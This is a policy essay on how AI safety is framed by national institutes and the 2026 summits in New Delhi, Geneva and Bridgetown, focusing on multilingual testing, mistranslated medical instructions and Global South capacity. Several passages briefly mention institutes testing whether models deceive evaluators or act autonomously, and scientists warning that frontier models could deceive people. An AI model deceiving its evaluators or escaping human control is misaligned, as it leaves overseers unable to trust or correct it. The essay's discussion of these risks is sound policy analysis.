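The MIT AI Risk Repository, which researchers compiled from published lists of AI risks, has seven domains. It puts "unequal performance across groups" under discrimination and toxicity, and "lack of capability or robustness" under AI system safety, failures and limitations, the domain that also includes AI systems pursuing their own goals.

The screening tool fits best under robustness, since it fails when conditions change. The mistranslated prescription could go under system safety or discrimination. If a translation tool were equally bad in every language, its errors would be a system safety problem. A tool that is good in French and bad in Tigrinya looks more like discrimination, although the Tigrinya-speaking patient faces the same danger from both. The missing tool has no obvious place, except perhaps under socioeconomic harms,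 where the repository lists the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

This does little harm in a catalogue, because a user can search every domain. It matters more if an institute adopts one domain as its remit and assumes that someone else covers the others.

### What national institutes test

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Orembo describes a similar agenda at safety institutes generally. They test whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks, deceive evaluators or act autonomously in unsafe ways.

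India announced its own institute a few weeks before Britain renamed its institute, and gave it a different job. Universities and other research bodies do much of the work, and the early projects included reducing bias, auditing algorithms, protecting privacy and making a model forget data. A researcher who wanted to audit welfare software would fit well in the Indian programme, but in Britain would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to the data protection regulator. Both choices are defensible. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, while many can audit a welfare system, so a specialised British institute makes sense as long as other bodies carry out those audits.

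Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that he thought Kenya was the only member from the Global South. The list of founding members largely supports his claim. When the network first met in November 2024, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and the only one without a high-income economy. The one possible exception to Thigo's claim is Singapore, which is rich but belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN.

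As a member, Kenya has taken part in joint work such as the ten-language safety tests that Vij and colleagues describe. Orembo welcomes this and a scheme in which Kenya's communications regulator supervises new AI applications, but says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems itself.

### New Delhi

Each of the three large international meetings of 2026 moved the boundary a little. The first was India's AI Impact Summit in February. Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI programme, described its main result for safety in the session that Digital Watch transcribed. He said the frontier AI companies had committed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of performance in many languages.

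Both commitments could help with the cases discussed here. Usage data might show how often people ask a general chatbot to translate medical instructions, which outsiders can't count, and multilingual tests might show how often it gets them wrong. But the commitments are voluntary, and Singh himself asked how companies would share the data and how anyone would make sure they complied. A good exam score in Swahili also wouldn't show whether a model refuses dangerous requests in that language.

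The session launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its title had promised an "AI Safety Research Network", so the organisers used both names for the same thing. Urvashi Aneja, of Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of AI models in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in a database of incidents
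- work on how governments buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, with a study of effects on jobs in the Global South
- an assessment of whether existing AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other clinicians

The first and last projects could catch failures like the mistranslated prescription, and the procurement work could lead a ministry to demand a local trial before buying a screening tool or benefits software. None of the five projects is about loss of control. Thigo suggested that the network go further and publish its own report on AI safety, defining the term broadly. He said that safety must include environmental damage, bias and misinformation.

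Balaraman Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and sits on the UN panel, raised a more practical worry. He pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and called for them to coordinate. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* describes another, a network of governments for AI capacity-building to which 14 countries, including India and Kenya, had nominated institutions. A country with two or three AI specialists can't send them to every meeting, and the networks could easily duplicate each other's work, for example by writing much the same test for Swahili.

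### Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6 and 7 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described the meeting's central question as whether AI can benefit everyone safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm. That question is broad enough to cover nearly everything in dispute.

The session on safety was narrower. By Orembo's account, its theme was making national rules compatible, so nobody had to agree on a definition of safety. Scientists warned that frontier models could deceive people. A middle group of countries wanted common standards. Most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity. A delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and Costa Rica's science minister said that when infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence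 about AI's risks. These complaints are about who decides, and a government could make them whichever definition of safety it preferred.

Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in a discussion of AI. That would leave only 82 of the UN's 193 members with any earlier experience, which is hard to reconcile with a remark by another UN official, Quintin Chou-Lambert, that more than 100 countries had engaged in the New Delhi summit. Even if the true number of newcomers was much lower, many governments were new to an agenda that others had been shaping since the Bletchley summit.

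### Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Its programme treated safety and access separately. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) explains that the summit would open discussion of a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, while a second roundtable would cover access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, because developing countries feared missing out on AI's benefits. Dangerous mistranslations are relevant to both discussions.

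The speakers did more to connect safety and inclusion. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, says Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, views the two as inseparable and believes that a state which cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. This argument is better than a general appeal for inclusion because it explains the connection. Regulators must be able to test a model to stop a dangerous one, whether the danger is a cyberattack or a wrong medical dose.

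According to the UN's account in allAfrica (2026), Guterres asked for a common foundation for AI safety, with shared approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models and help for every country to put these measures into practice. He said the summit could strengthen countries' ability to test whether systems work safely in local contexts. He also cited the panel's finding that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

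Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants asked for two quite different things: support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and regional pools of specialised AI chips so that every country would have some computing power. The summit's formal call asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finland's transport ministry likewise concluded that AI should be well governed and its benefits more evenly shared.

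None of this is binding. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that the proposed framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. Guterres wants governments to agree on it within a year, but he leaves office at the end of 2026.

### Whether the wider agenda weakened attention to severe risks

Some people think these summits now neglect the dangers that prompted the first one. This criticism was strongest after the Paris summit of February 2025, much of which was about investment, jobs and the public benefits of AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" and asked for more attention to the security risks of advanced AI. Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, partly because it thought the text did not adequately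 address national security.

The critics have a point about summits. At a two-day meeting, ministers who spend a morning on access to chips have less time to discuss loss of control. A broad declaration is also easier to sign, because a government can endorse inclusive, safe and sustainable AI without agreeing to test any models.

The record since then gives the complaint less support. The UN panel has a very broad mandate, and it chose loss of control for its first brief. At Bridgetown, where developing countries had a large say, participants asked for human control of frontier models. Norway and Finland had started a separate call for such control, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by then. Widening the agenda doesn't seem to have pushed the severe risks off it. An obvious explanation is that the OpenAI incident had frightened governments, and a quieter year might have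 gone differently. This record also doesn't show that governments have done enough, since it is much easier to give a risk attention than to enforce limits on it.

The opposite worry deserves equal weight. Specialised institutes have staff and arrangements to test models for severe risks, while efforts to address unequal performance consist mostly of pledges, plus a network that began work this year.

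### Access to models

How a harm is classified affects what its investigators are allowed to see. Safety institutes can examine some models before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Orembo notes that countries outside the network miss this chance, and Thigo said that his colleagues have to evaluate models from outside.

How much early access matters depends on the failure. Nigatu and colleagues needed no special access to find that Google Translate rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides", because anyone can use it. With early access, they could have reported the error before a patient could encounter it. Early access is more useful for testing safeguards, because a developer can strengthen a model's refusals in Hausa most easily before millions of people are using the model.

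Access to frontier models would not have helped Amnesty International investigate the benefits algorithm. Amnesty needed to examine software belonging to an Indian state, and no arrangement with OpenAI or Google would have made that possible. People who want such cases labelled as safety in order to gain access may therefore be disappointed. They would need a law on public algorithms or a contract that allows auditors to examine the software.

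Mottley also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, and suggested making this a condition of sale. A small country would have trouble negotiating this on its own. It would also need a plan for the clinics that had come to depend on the model.

### Money for tests

Language tests can also attract funding without being labelled as safety work. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier AI companies, set a five-year goal of helping people use AI in their own language and voice. The joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for open data and for tests that model-makers use, and mentions the risk of inaccurate translation. The foundation files it under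 "AI for Equity". This is much the same work that Aneja's network does as trustworthy AI and the UN panel recommends as capacity-building, but philanthropists are backing it as equity.

Labelling the work "AI safety" or "AI for good" may still influence what the tests measure. A programme that wants three billion people to use AI will count how many can use it. A safety institute would measure how often the answers injure someone, and might advise against using the system for medicine. A funder of language tests could require both measurements at little extra cost, because the main expense is finding native speakers with the right expertise, and they can check whether an answer is dangerous when they check whether it is wrong.

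Incident response is still underfunded, whatever label it is given. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

### Whose evidence counts

The UN panel reviews existing research, so it can report only what someone has studied. It acknowledges that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. If no institute tests for a harm, the next assessment will tend to omit it, and institutes may then see the omission as a reason not to test for it.

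Evidence of benefit needs the same scrutiny. The panel writes that AI screening in India, together with an existing network of care, has saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. It cites the study of Thai clinics by Beede and colleagues and the study of the software's accuracy in India, but neither measured whether patients kept their sight. The claim may be true, since early treatment prevents blindness, but those studies don't establish it.

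Orembo proposes that Africa produce more of the evidence itself. She recommends a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few of the continent's 54 countries could build one on their own. She also wants civil society groups involved, because they often see harms before officials do. Segun and colleagues also proposed an African institute, the UN panel suggests regional ones, and Thigo asked for the new network to have regional branches.

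A regional institute seems well suited to testing models. One good set of medical tests in Hausa or Swahili would serve every country where people speak that language, and companies would find it harder to refuse the African Union than a single small state. The institute would be less suited to testing deployments, because it wouldn't know which clinics in Malawi have a specialist or how long a family in Kano waits for an appeal. National ministries would have to find that out and send the results to the institute, so that the next country to buy the same system could read them.
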